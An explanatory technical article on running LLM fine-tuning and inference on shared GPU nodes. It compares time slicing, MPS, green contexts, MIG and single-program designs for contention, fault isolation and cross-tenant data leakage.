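# Sharing GPU nodes between fine-tuning and inference: contention, data leakage and isolation

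## What a GPU node contains and what fine-tuning and serving ask of it

A GPU node is a server with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. Companies use these nodes both to serve language models and to fine-tune them. Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests, with a promised response time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as a law firm's contracts, to suit a particular use. Serving leaves much of the hardware idle because requests come in bursts. Fine-tuning can usually wait, so researchers have built systems that run both on the same node, and even on the same GPU. But the jobs slow each other down, and if they belong to different owners, one owner may learn something about the other's data. How serious either problem is depends largely on which parts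 of the machine the jobs share.

### Inside the server

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a representative GPU node. It holds eight H100 GPUs, two 56-core CPUs, 2 TB of host memory (the CPUs' main memory), disks and network cards. The CPUs run the operating system and the serving or training program. That program does its heavy arithmetic by launching kernels, which are functions that the CPU starts and the GPU executes. It launches them in a long stream, several for each layer of the model.

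Each GPU has its own device memory, separate from the host's. Data travels between the two over PCIe, the general-purpose link that also serves disks and network cards. GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink, a faster link that runs through switch chips. On an eight-GPU H100 board, as NVIDIA describes it, every GPU connects to all four switches, so any GPU can communicate with any other at full speed. Operators need this speed because many models do not fit on one GPU. They split such a model across several GPUs, which then exchange partial results at every layer. Llama-3-70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory.

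A GPU's basic compute unit is the streaming multiprocessor (SM). Each SM has a small private cache, the L1. All SMs share a larger cache, the L2, which sits between the L1s and device memory. The caches are needed because device memory responds even more slowly than a CPU's main memory, as Gu, Levine and colleagues point out in *Behind Bars*. The table gives the sizes and link speeds that NVIDIA (2022) published for the H100, and the memory bandwidth that Singh (2026) uses in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

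| Part of an H100 | Size or speed | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units (SMs) | 132 | Kernels |
| L1 cache and shared memory | 256 KB per SM | One SM |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | All SMs |
| Device memory | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | All SMs |
| PCIe (Gen 5) | 128 GB/s, both directions together | GPU, CPUs, disks, network |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s, both directions together | The GPUs of the node |

Two programs on separate SMs thus have separate L1 caches, but they still share the L2 cache, device memory and the links.

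Later machines keep the same layout but have more GPU memory. NVIDIA's DGX B200 also has eight GPUs, two CPUs and 2 TB of host memory, but its GPU memory is 1,440 GB, up from 640 GB. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the Rubin GPU, which is now ramping into full production, are 288 GB of memory and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the prefill phase, the GPU processes all 1,000 tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each with a full pass through the model.

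Each new token depends on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention. For every token, every layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, keys and values. Attention matches the current token against the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values accordingly. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the GPU does not have to compute them again for each new token. Its size in bytes for one request is

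2 × L × n × d × s × w

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads (parallel attention units) per layer, d the length of each head's vectors, s the number of tokens so far and w the bytes per stored number. The 2 stands for keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of length 128, which at two bytes per number comes to 327,680 bytes per token. The 1,000-token prompt therefore needs about 0.33 GB. A request of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, more than half the memory of an H100.

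Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the GPU. By Singh's arithmetic, an H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from device memory, so it must do about 295 operations per byte to keep its compute units busy. When it decodes a single request, it does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight it reads, or one operation per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits its speed, and the compute units are mostly idle. In prefill, the GPU reads each weight once for all 1,000 tokens of the prompt, so it does roughly 1,000 operations per byte and compute becomes the limit.

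Serving software narrows this gap by batching requests, or decoding many of them together, so that one read of the weights serves them all. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache reads, because each request has its own cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attention in the decode phase is limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

Measurements match the arithmetic. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled four models on an H100 in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*. SM utilization during the dense layers' matrix multiplications was 73 to 97% in prefill from scratch, and 6.5 to 12.7% in decode with one to eight requests at a time. With 32 requests, one model reached about 72%, but the hardware multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, so the requests filled only half of each block. The other half was padding, which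 a second job cannot use either. A utilization percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity is left for a fine-tuning job.

Decode leaves compute to spare but very little memory bandwidth. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Harli*, a system that runs fine-tuning beside decode. With an 8-billion-parameter model, decode used 85% of the memory bandwidth on average and 40% of the SMs' capacity. Siavashi and colleagues saw much lower SM use at small batch sizes, in a different set-up and with a different way of averaging, but the imbalance was in the same direction.

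Operators hold serving to latency targets, called service-level objectives (SLOs). One target covers the time to the first token, including any wait before prefill starts. Another covers the time for each later token; Xu and colleagues used 40 milliseconds in one of their tests. A shortage of GPU memory also delays the first token, because a new request has to wait until there is free space for its keys and values.

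### One fine-tuning step

A fine-tuning job repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, the GPU runs some training examples through the model and measures how far its predictions are from the desired text. It also saves each layer's intermediate results, called activations. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse, using the activations to compute gradients, which indicate how the error would change if each trainable value changed slightly. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to update those values. The whole text of each example is available from the start, so the GPU can process its tokens in parallel, as it does in prefill. Fine-tuning therefore relies mainly on compute, which decode leaves underused.

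Training every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because each one needs a gradient and usually some optimizer state too. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weight matrix W and adds the product of two small matrices, so that a layer computes

h(x) = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. The product BA has the same shape as W, but the job trains only the r(d + k) values in B and A, which together form the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trained values, or about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. Because the job only reads W, a serving process and a fine-tuning process can share one copy of the model in device memory.

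LoRA reduces activation memory far less, because the backward pass still goes through the whole model and needs the activations. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for sharing GPU memory between fine-tuning and inference, measured a LoRA step on one 1,024-token example with Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a 24-billion-parameter model. The step used 15.8 GiB on top of the frozen weights (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The adapter, its gradients and its optimizer state took up only 0.4 GiB. Most of the rest was saved activations, which the job no longer needs once the step ends.

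### The case for sharing

The argument for fine-tuning models on serving hardware is that operators must keep capacity in reserve for bursts of requests, that they cannot release it between bursts, and that fine-tuning can use it in the meantime because it tolerates interruption.

Most large services already use autoscaling, in which software adds or removes replicas (complete running copies of the model) as load changes. Autoscaling works well for slow changes, such as the difference between day and night. In BurstGPT, a published record of real request traffic, the request rate changed by a median factor of only 1.25 from one five-minute interval to the next. To leave room for faster changes, platforms set usage targets below 100%. Google Cloud's *Scale inference nodes by using autoscaling* gives a default target of 60% for CPU or GPU usage, whichever is higher. Customers can change this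 target, and CPU usage may be what triggers scaling, so the default shows that the platform is designed to keep spare capacity, but not that each GPU is idle 40% of the time, as Yang and colleagues infer.

Yang and colleagues' own measurement is better evidence for fast bursts. On one H100 serving the 24-billion-parameter model, the KV cache varied between 3.9 and 14.8 GiB over 227 seconds, and it could grow 3.2-fold within ten seconds. Autoscalers cannot keep up with such growth, because starting a replica and loading the model can take several minutes.

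The operator also cannot give back the unused part of a GPU. Autoscaling removes whole replicas, and by default it waits until five minutes after load falls. On Google Cloud's platform, a deployment keeps at least one replica even with no traffic, unless the customer opts into a preview feature. In the test with the single H100, the weights took 43.9 GiB and 20 to 31 GiB was unused. Under heavier load, the KV cache outgrew one GPU, so the replica had to span two, each with 32 to 44 GiB unused.

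Fine-tuning tolerates interruption because people judge a job by how much data it processes in an hour or a day, and nobody is waiting for its next token. A pause delays the job but leaves the result intact, although software that aborts a step halfway loses the work in that step. The job also has to fit in memory, and the one-example step, at 15.8 GiB, fits into the 20 to 31 GiB that stood idle, but without a comfortable margin. Demand for fine-tuning seems real, since Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed 256,295 adapter repositories by September 2026. However, that figure counts published adapters, not jobs waiting for a GPU.

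The argument is coherent, but the memory figures come from one model on one type of GPU, serving requests replayed from a trace. A service with long prompts may have much less idle memory. A single 128,000-token request to Llama-3-70B needs more memory than was idle on that H100.

### Who would share, and what can go wrong

In the simplest arrangement, one company owns both jobs. It serves a model to its users and fine-tunes the same model overnight or between bursts of requests. Its main concern is that fine-tuning will delay responses enough for users to notice. It may still have reason to keep the jobs apart, for instance if its engineers aren't allowed to see users' prompts.

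In the other arrangement, different customers of a cloud or model provider, known as tenants, share GPUs. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Hugging Face both support fine-tuning for customers. This gives both companies an incentive to run customers' fine-tuning on the GPUs that serve other customers, because a provider with many tenants has more idle gaps to fill and more jobs to fill them with, but it does not establish that either does so. The tenants also do not trust one another, and some may be able to run their own code on the GPU. Three separate things can go wrong.

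One effect of sharing is slowdown. Contention means that two jobs need the same limited resource at the same time. Interference is how much one job's presence changes the other's speed. If decode takes 30 milliseconds per token alone and 36 beside a fine-tuning job, the interference is 20%. Assigning each job its own SMs does not prevent interference. *Guaranteeing Semantic and Performance Determinism in Flexible GPU Sharing* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) identifies memory bandwidth and the last-level cache (the L2 on these GPUs) as resources that jobs still compete for.

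A tenant who times their own program can also infer from its delays what a neighbor is doing. This is a side channel if the neighbor reveals the information unintentionally, and a covert channel if the neighbor causes the delays on purpose to send data to a tenant it is not allowed to communicate with. Gu and colleagues built both on an H100 from a single effect, in which certain activity by one program delays certain memory reads by another. In the covert channel, the sender caused delays to transmit a 1 and stayed idle to transmit a 0. In the side channel, the attacker timed the delays caused by a language model's normal operation and used them to estimate the number of input and output tokens, without reading the text itself.

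Residual data, meaning contents that remain in memory after their owner releases it, can expose the text. Releasing memory only marks it as free, and erasing it takes a separate write. If nothing erases the memory before the next program receives it, that program may find prompts, cached keys and values, training examples or adapter weights there, even if the two jobs never run at the same time. Scheduling work to keep serving within its latency target does not prevent this leak. Wiping every page of memory between owners does, but one tenant could still time another's work.

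## Five ways to put two jobs on one node

An operator can put a fine-tuning job on a serving node in five ways. The two jobs can each have their own GPUs, take turns on one GPU (time slicing), run on one GPU at the same time, or run in separate hardware partitions of one GPU. The fifth way is to run a single program that trains and serves from one copy of the model.

The differences between these methods depend largely on contexts. NVIDIA's *Concepts* defines a context as the GPU's equivalent of a CPU process. A context holds a program's memory allocations and gives the program its own address space, so a memory address in one context does not lead to another context's data.

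### Separate GPUs

On an eight-GPU node, an operator might give six GPUs to serving and two to fine-tuning. Each program creates contexts only on its own GPUs, and the driver (the system software that controls the GPUs) sends the program's kernels only to those GPUs, so neither job can take SMs, cache or device memory from the other. The jobs still share the CPUs that launch their kernels, the host memory that holds their data, and the server's PCIe and NVLink connections and power supply.

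This is the simplest arrangement, but it leaves the spare capacity on the six serving GPUs unused. The other four arrangements can put both jobs on the same GPU.

### Time slicing

When two ordinary programs use one NVIDIA GPU, they take turns by default. Suppose a serving program launches a decode step while a fine-tuning program is halfway through a backward pass. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, describe the path that the work takes:

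1. Each program puts its kernels and memory copies into a stream, a queue whose commands run in order.
2. The driver collects each program's work into a time slice group and enters the group in a run list, together with its context.
3. A scheduler in the GPU's hardware goes through the run list in rotation. It activates one group and sends that group's commands to the GPU.
4. If a kernel is still running when its time slice ends, the GPU switches to the next context and finishes the kernel in a later slice.

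Each switch takes about 100 microseconds, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). Waiting for a turn adds more delay. If both programs always have work and get equal turns, a decode step that takes 30 milliseconds alone will take about 60, which would miss a 40-millisecond target. Only one context is active at a time, so fine-tuning can't use the SMs left idle during decode's turn.

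Software can also end a turn early. The driver submits each program's work through channels, and the GPU schedules the channels on its run list. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pauses a program by disabling its channels. The GPU then saves the registers and other on-chip state of the running kernels so they can resume later. This takes less than a millisecond on one GPU. On eight GPUs, it took more than five milliseconds until the researchers changed one line of the driver, which had been handling the GPUs one after another.

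Time-sliced programs take turns computing, but their weights, caches and activations all stay in device memory, so they have to fit together. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time slicing provides no memory or fault isolation. Yet NVIDIA's definition of a context includes a separate address space and fault isolation, and Xing and colleagues count stronger isolation as an advantage of time slicing. Both can be right about memory, because one program can't read the other's data through ordinary addresses but can use up the space the other needs. The statements about faults conflict, so an operator should not rely on a crash staying within one program.

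### Running at the same moment

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run kernels on a GPU simultaneously instead of taking turns. When a program first uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, the driver looks for an MPS control process on the machine. If it finds one, the control process makes sure an MPS server is running, and the program connects to the server as a client. The server owns the scheduling resources that the clients share, but each client sends its kernels directly to the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. The clients keep separate address spaces.

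By default, the clients compete for all the SMs. A kernel consists of many thread blocks, which the GPU distributes over the SMs. If fine-tuning blocks already fill every SM, a newly launched decode kernel has to wait until some of those blocks finish.

With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), the operator can limit each client to a percentage of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). At 25%, a fine-tuning job could use about 33 of an H100's 132 SMs. The limit doesn't reserve any SMs for the client, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* notes that kernels from different clients may still run on the same SM. A newer mode, static partitioning, gives each partition exclusive SMs, so inference can't use fine-tuning's idle SMs during a burst of requests.

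MPS can also cap how much device memory a client allocates. But neither the percentage limit nor static partitioning divides the L2 cache or memory bandwidth, so decode has no protection for bandwidth, the resource it needs most.

If one client causes a fatal GPU fault, every client on that GPU receives the error and has to exit before the server accepts new ones. The fault also reaches any other GPUs those clients use, so a bug in a fine-tuning job on one GPU could bring down a serving replica that spans all eight. From driver version r610, static partitioning limits part of this damage because the driver can trace a fault in an SM to the partition that owns it and stop only the client responsible. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* calls this partial isolation, since other failures may still affect every client.

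If an operator kills a fine-tuning job while its kernels are still running, the remaining MPS clients may hang or produce corrupted results. The operator has to end the job's GPU work through MPS first.

MPS is also designed for clients that cooperate. By default, it serves one Linux user at a time, and another user's programs wait until the first user's have exited. An administrator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA advises doing so only where isolation between users "can be safely disregarded", which rules out MPS for tenants who do not trust each other.

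Green contexts divide the SMs within one program, which creates a context tied to specific SMs and launches one kind of work there. In an example from NVIDIA's *Green Contexts*, a long kernel occupies the whole GPU and delays an urgent one. If the program confines the long kernel to 80% of the SMs, the urgent kernel can start at once on the rest, though the long one may take longer. Two unrelated kernels may also run one after the other, even when SMs are free, if they share a work queue (a hardware queue that feeds the GPU), so green contexts can use separate queues. Even then, NVIDIA does not guarantee that the kernels will run simultaneously.

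The reservation may also fail to keep other kernels off the reserved SMs. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Green-context SM provisioning vs the primary context*, a user reported giving 8 of a GPU's 36 SMs to a green context for urgent work. Kernels launched in the ordinary way still ran on those 8, and the urgent work's 95th-percentile time rose from 0.59 to 2.97 milliseconds. When the user moved the competing kernels into a second green context on the other SMs, the urgent work's median time rose by only about a microsecond. This is one user's test, but it suggests that both jobs need green contexts, not only the urgent one. AMD's *Execution contexts* describes a similar feature for AMD GPUs and compares it directly to green contexts.

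### MIG partitions

With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an administrator divides the hardware before either job starts. The A100, the H100's predecessor and the example in NVIDIA's guide, has seven slices of SMs and eight of memory. Each memory slice includes its own part of the L2 cache and its own memory controllers. The administrator combines slices into partitions, which NVIDIA calls GPU instances, choosing from a fixed list of sizes. A 40 GB A100 can hold one instance with four-sevenths of the SMs and another with three-sevenths, each with 20 GB of memory.

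MIG separates running jobs along the whole path to memory. When an SM needs data that isn't in its L1 cache, it sends a request through the crossbar, the on-chip network between the SMs and the L2 cache. If the data isn't in the L2 either, a memory controller fetches it from device memory over a memory channel. Gu and colleagues describe each MIG instance as having its own SMs, crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and channels. A decode kernel in one instance and a fine-tuning kernel in another can therefore run in parallel and read memory over separate paths. NVIDIA (2025) promises predictable speed even if a neighboring instance overloads its own cache and memory channels.

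MIG doesn't guarantee to protect all the hardware that jobs share, such as the PCIe bus, an example given by Gu and colleagues. The partitions also share the GPU's power budget, and the timing signal that the same researchers found on the H100 crossed from one instance to another.

The main drawback is rigidity. On an 80 GB A100, the largest instance short of the whole GPU has 40 GB, so the 24-billion-parameter model in Yang and colleagues' test, whose weights alone took 43.9 GiB, would not fit. GPUs with more memory ease this problem. Half of a B200's 180 GB would hold the weights and a sizable KV cache. But the administrator can resize instances only when they are idle, and so can't give serving more memory during a ten-second burst.

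MIG also suits only jobs that fit on one GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, instances on different GPUs can't exchange data directly, and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, doesn't work with MIG. A model as large as Llama-3-70B therefore needs whole GPUs. MIG isn't available on every NVIDIA GPU either. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists data center models from the A100 to the B200 with up to seven instances each, and a few workstation and server cards with two or four.

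AMD's counterpart to MIG on its MI300X GPU is Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX). Gu and colleagues describe the two as similar, but they had no AMD GPU to test. They told AMD about their attack on MIG, and it is still unknown whether a similar attack works on CPX.

### One program that trains and serves

In the last arrangement, one program loads the model once and does both jobs. Requests and LoRA training steps use the same frozen weights, and a request also uses the user's adapter if there is one. The program puts the two jobs in separate streams within one context, so the GPU can run kernels from both at once. Because the program launches all the work, it can also control when to hold training back.

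The main benefit of running both jobs in one program is that they can share one copy of the model, which saves memory. Two copies of the 24-billion-parameter model would need 87.8 GiB, more than an H100 has, before counting any KV cache or activations. Separate processes under MPS can also share a copy, using CUDA's inter-process communication to share device memory. Separate MIG instances can't, so each needs its own copy.

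In return, the operator gives up nearly all isolation. The two streams share an address space, the SMs, the caches and memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA notes that an error in one stream affects the whole process. A bug in the training code could crash serving, or read or overwrite the cached keys and values of users' requests. The program can use green contexts to give each job its own SMs, but this doesn't protect the data. If the requests and the training examples belong to different customers, only the program's own code separates their data.

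### What each arrangement separates

In the table, both jobs are on the same node. Green contexts have their own row because, unlike MPS, they work within one program.

| Arrangement | Address space | Compute units (SMs) | L2 cache and memory bandwidth | Faults | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GPUs | Separate | Separate | Separate | Mostly separate | Driver, host memory, PCIe and NVLink connections, server power |
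| Time slicing | Separate | Used in turns | Used in turns | Sources conflict | All of the above, plus device memory capacity and the GPU's own links and power budget |
| MPS | Separate | Shared; caps or exclusive SMs optional | Shared | Shared; partly separate with static partitioning | Same as time slicing |
| Green contexts | Shared | Assigned to each context | Shared | Shared | Same as time slicing |
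| MIG | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Driver, host memory, PCIe, power |
| One program | Shared | Shared, unless it uses green contexts | Shared | Shared | Everything, including the program's own code |

If one company owns both jobs, the compute and bandwidth columns matter most, because they show how much fine-tuning can slow down serving. Tenants who don't trust each other need at least separate address spaces, which rules out green contexts and the single program unless the tenants trust the provider's code.

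### Virtual machines, containers and Kubernetes

Cloud customers rarely choose among these modes directly. They rent a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, or run a container, a packaged program that shares the host's operating system. Neither divides the GPU by itself, so a container's GPU isolation depends on the sharing mode it uses, such as time slicing or MIG.

The operator can give a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called passthrough, or use NVIDIA's vGPU software to give each machine part of a GPU as a virtual GPU. A virtual GPU uses either time slicing or a MIG instance. In a technical brief on the A100, NVIDIA listed up to ten virtual GPUs with time slicing and up to seven with MIG. Only MIG gave each one dedicated compute, but both kinds had separate address spaces. With time slicing, the operator can also choose among the best-effort, equal-share and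 fixed-share policies that NVIDIA lists for dividing the time.

MIG and time-slicing can be combined. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* says the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition supports four MIG instances with up to three time-sliced virtual GPUs in each, so up to twelve virtual machines can share the card. When the card is full, each virtual machine is separated by hardware from nine of the others and takes turns with the other two. A virtual GPU sold as "MIG-backed" may therefore share its partition with other customers.

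Kubernetes, a system for assigning containers to machines, normally gives a job exclusive use of each GPU it requests. To turn on time slicing, an administrator sets a number of replicas per GPU. With four replicas, a machine with one GPU advertises four, and Kubernetes can assign each to a different pod (a group of containers that start together). A replica only gives a pod permission to use the GPU. A pod that requests two does not get twice the time, because the GPU divides its time equally among processes, not pods. Suppose a fine-tuning pod and a serving pod have one replica each. If the fine-tuning pod runs three busy processes and the serving pod runs one, fine-tuning gets about three-quarters of the GPU's time. An administrator who expects an equal split could badly underestimate the effect on users.

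Kubernetes exposes MIG instances as separate resources named by size, and a pod requests one much as it would request a GPU. NVIDIA also allows time slicing within an instance. AWS warns in its Kubernetes documentation that requesting time slicing on a MIG device doesn't change how the hardware behaves, and recommends MPS for sharing an instance among containers. For whole GPUs under MPS, a recent option lets administrators limit each container's device memory. According to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*, this option requires CUDA 13.4 or later and excludes MIG devices.

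Sharing also makes it harder to tell which job is causing a slowdown. Under time slicing, NVIDIA's standard metrics exporter for Kubernetes can't link GPU measurements to individual containers. Under MPS, monitoring tools attribute all the clients' activity to the MPS server.

### A hard case: reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning combines generation and training in one job. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The job repeats this cycle many times, often using the same GPUs for generation and training.

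Generation needs memory for a KV cache, while training needs it for activations, gradients and optimizer state. Liu and colleagues note that inference within training tends to arrive in large periodic batches, which makes memory use volatile. Keeping the data for both phases in device memory leaves each phase less room, but moving some of it to host memory makes every change of phase take longer.

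If generation and training count as separate jobs, they contend for memory, but not for SMs as long as they strictly alternate. They are technically one job, and contention requires two, but the definition is more useful if "job" covers any piece of work with its own demands, whoever owns it.

The risk from leakage depends on who owns the data. Here both phases handle the same owner's prompts and answers, so nothing that one phase could learn from the other's delays or leftover memory would reach an outsider. Fault isolation is also of little value, since training can't continue for long without new answers. MIG would be a poor choice because it would confine each phase to part of the GPU while the rest sat idle. It works better to give each phase the whole GPU and switch when the phase ends.

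A second tenant is involved only if the operator runs someone else's work during the job's idle periods or gives the GPUs to another customer afterwards. The first is realistic, since Liu and colleagues count some stages of this kind of training among the latency-critical workloads that can share GPUs with less urgent jobs.

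## Contention: what the jobs compete for and what it costs

A fine-tuning job and a serving job on one node can compete for at least eight resources. What the user notices depends on which resource runs short. Jobs on separate GPUs compete mainly for the last four resources in the table.

| Resource | What fine-tuning does with it | What it disturbs in serving | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
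| Compute units (SMs) | Large matrix multiplications | Prefill, and decode kernels that find no free SM | Late first token, slow later tokens |
| Memory bandwidth | Reads weights, writes and rereads activations | Decode | Slow later tokens |
| L2 cache | Displaces serving's data | Kernels that reuse data, probably mostly in prefill | Late first token |
| Memory capacity | Stores weights and activations | Space for new requests' KV cache | Late first token, stalled or rejected requests |
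| PCIe | Loads training data, swaps weights to and from host memory | Loading of stored KV caches | Late first token |
| NVLink | Exchanges gradients or partial results | Models split across GPUs | Late first token, slow later tokens |
| Host memory | Stores training data and swapped-out weights | KV caches stored outside the GPU | Late first token |
| CPU time | Prepares data, launches kernels | Prompt processing and kernel launches | Late first token, timeouts |

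### Compute units

Prefill and fine-tuning both rely on large matrix multiplications, so they compete directly for SMs. In tests by Xu and colleagues, prefill throughput could level off with a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, so one request may be enough to keep the GPU busy. If fine-tuning takes SMs at that point, the first token will arrive later.

Decode leaves more room. The same researchers recorded how much of the SMs and memory bandwidth each decode kernel used, and weighted the kernels by running time. This gave the averages of 40% for SMs and 85% for bandwidth, and both changed little as requests grew longer. A count of warps, the groups of 32 threads in which a GPU executes its work, helps explain the low SM figure. The GPU divides the output of a matrix multiplication into tiles of 16 by 16 numbers and assigns each tile to one warp. With a batch of 64 requests and a model width of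 4,096, that makes

(64 / 16) × (4,096 / 16) = 4 × 256 = 1,024 warps

The GPU in this example, an Ada 6000, has 142 SMs. The researchers count 32 warps per SM, or 4,544 in total, so the multiplication fills less than a quarter of the available warp slots.

Free capacity on a GPU doesn't guarantee that two jobs can run at once. A kernel's thread blocks stay on their SMs until all their threads finish, and a new block can start only where enough registers, shared memory and thread slots are free. Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* with a kernel that only waits for about 10 milliseconds. On an H100, the 90th-percentile time per token for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.5 milliseconds alone to 16.6 beside the waiting kernel. The waiting kernel held only 2,048 of the 65,536 registers on each SM, but one of the first decode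 kernels needed 64,512 for a single block, so it couldn't start until the wait was over.

If blocks from both jobs do fit on the same SM, they compete for its instruction slots. Another test by the same researchers used an RTX 3090, on which each SM could issue at most four instructions per cycle. A 1-billion-parameter model took 5.6 milliseconds per token alone and 6.2 beside a kernel that issued 2.9 instructions per cycle. When the kernel issued 3.45, the time rose to 10.7 milliseconds. Once the SM is nearly full, a small increase in one job's activity can therefore slow the other considerably.

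*LeMix* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when training and serving shared GPUs without careful scheduling, later requests also had to wait for long backward passes to finish, especially under heavy traffic.

Giving each job its own SMs, for example with green contexts, removes these conflicts with a modest slowdown. When Elvinger and colleagues confined decode to 64 of an H100's 132 SMs, the time per token rose 19%, from 14.2 to 16.9 milliseconds, with no other job running. The slowdown was small relative to the share of SMs removed because memory bandwidth limited decode more than the number of SMs did.

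### Memory bandwidth and the L2 cache

Separate SMs still read from the same device memory. If decode already uses 85% of the bandwidth, fine-tuning can use only 15% before the two jobs together want more than the GPU has. Xu and colleagues describe what happens then with a simple model. Let B be the total bandwidth, and let f₁ and f₂ be the amounts that decode and fine-tuning would use alone. If f₁ + f₂ is greater than B, the GPU divides the bandwidth in proportion to demand, and decode slows down by the factor

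(f₁ + f₂) / B

If inference needs 85% of the bandwidth and fine-tuning needs 35%, total demand is 120%, and a token that takes 30 milliseconds when inference runs alone takes 36. The researchers measured a slowdown of up to 40% when fine-tuning ran beside inference. In this model, a 40% slowdown would correspond to a fine-tuning demand of 55%.

The effect also appears when the jobs use separate SMs. Elvinger and colleagues ran decode on 64 SMs and a memory-copying kernel on the other 68. As the copying kernel's bandwidth use rose to 81%, decode slowed from 16.9 to 22 milliseconds per token. Fine-tuning does far more arithmetic than copying for each byte it reads, so it would probably slow decode by less than the 30% measured here.

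Some pairs do much worse. In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave a high-priority inference job enough SMs to keep it within 10% of its full speed when alone. When another job ran on the remaining SMs, the high-priority job's 99th-percentile latency was 1.1 to 7 times its solo value. The neighbors were other inference jobs, including image and recommendation models, so the range shows that the slowdown depends heavily on the pair, but operators can't use it to predict the effect of fine-tuning.

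The jobs also share the L2 cache, where one job's data can displace data that the other was about to reuse. Elvinger and colleagues also ran two copying kernels on separate SMs of an H100, which has 50 MB of L2. When each copied 8 MB, all the data fit in the cache and neither slowed down. At 16 MB each, the inputs and outputs totaled 64 MB, and copying took 2.15 times as long. Beyond 26 MB each, the slowdown leveled off at about 12%, because a kernel with that much data gets little benefit from the cache even when it runs alone. Decode similarly reads most of its data from device memory, so it has little cached data to lose. Prefill uses the same weights for many tokens, so it probably loses more.

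### Memory capacity

Requests slow down when they lack bandwidth and may not start at all when they lack memory. The risk of a memory shortage is greatest during bursts, when the KV cache can triple within seconds.

Inference can also leave fine-tuning without memory, because serving software usually reserves almost all free GPU memory for the KV cache when it starts, even if the cache is nearly empty. Dividing each GPU into fixed shares is a poor remedy. Xu and colleagues gave inference 60% of the SMs and memory on each of two 40 GB A100s and left the rest for fine-tuning, which progressed more slowly than when each job had its own GPU.

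A fine-tuning job that is short of GPU memory can keep the frozen weights in host memory and load them one layer at a time. In the same researchers' system, loading a layer took longer than computing it, so fine-tuning sometimes had to wait for data. Loading weights this way also moves the contention from GPU memory to PCIe.

### PCIe and NVLink

PCIe 5.0 carries 64 GB/s in each direction, about 2% of an H100's memory bandwidth. Inference servers use this link if they store the KV caches of earlier conversations in host memory and load them back when a user returns. Reading a 50 GB cache takes 15 milliseconds from GPU memory and 800 milliseconds from host memory, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). If fine-tuning is loading weights over the same link and each job gets half the bandwidth, the user waits about 1.6 seconds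 for the cache to load.

MIG partitions don't prevent this, because they don't divide the PCIe link. Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025), in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, served a 7-billion-parameter model on A100s with fixed MIG partitions, alongside a training job and a job that constantly moved files between disk, host memory and GPU. The 99th-percentile time to the first token was 232 milliseconds, against a target of 200. A controller that resized partitions, moved jobs away from busy PCIe paths and throttled disk traffic cut this to 199 milliseconds but reduced throughput by 4%. Both of the other jobs were active in the test, so the delay can't be attributed to PCIe alone. But in a similar test with a different inference job, moving jobs to quieter paths alone cut the 99th percentile from 20.0 to 17.8 milliseconds.

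Time slicing doesn't remove PCIe contention. *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads* (2021) found that when inference shared a GPU with training under time slicing, its response times were predictable unless the two jobs' memory transfers interfered with each other.

The damage is greater on servers without NVLink, where GPUs also use PCIe to exchange data. Meng, Liu and Li (2026), in *ChunkFlow*, ran a video-generation model on two H100s connected only by PCIe. Loading each layer's weights from host memory raised the time per step from 1.31 to 1.89 seconds. When the GPUs had to exchange data partway through each layer, the next layer's weights were already being copied, and PCIe cannot prioritize the more urgent transfer. A single inference job produced both kinds of traffic in this test, but a fine-tuning job that swaps its weights would put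 the same kind of copies on the link.

*DualPath* (2026) describes the same conflict between KV cache copies and exchanges among GPUs. Its solution is to send the copies through a network card, which can give the exchanges priority.

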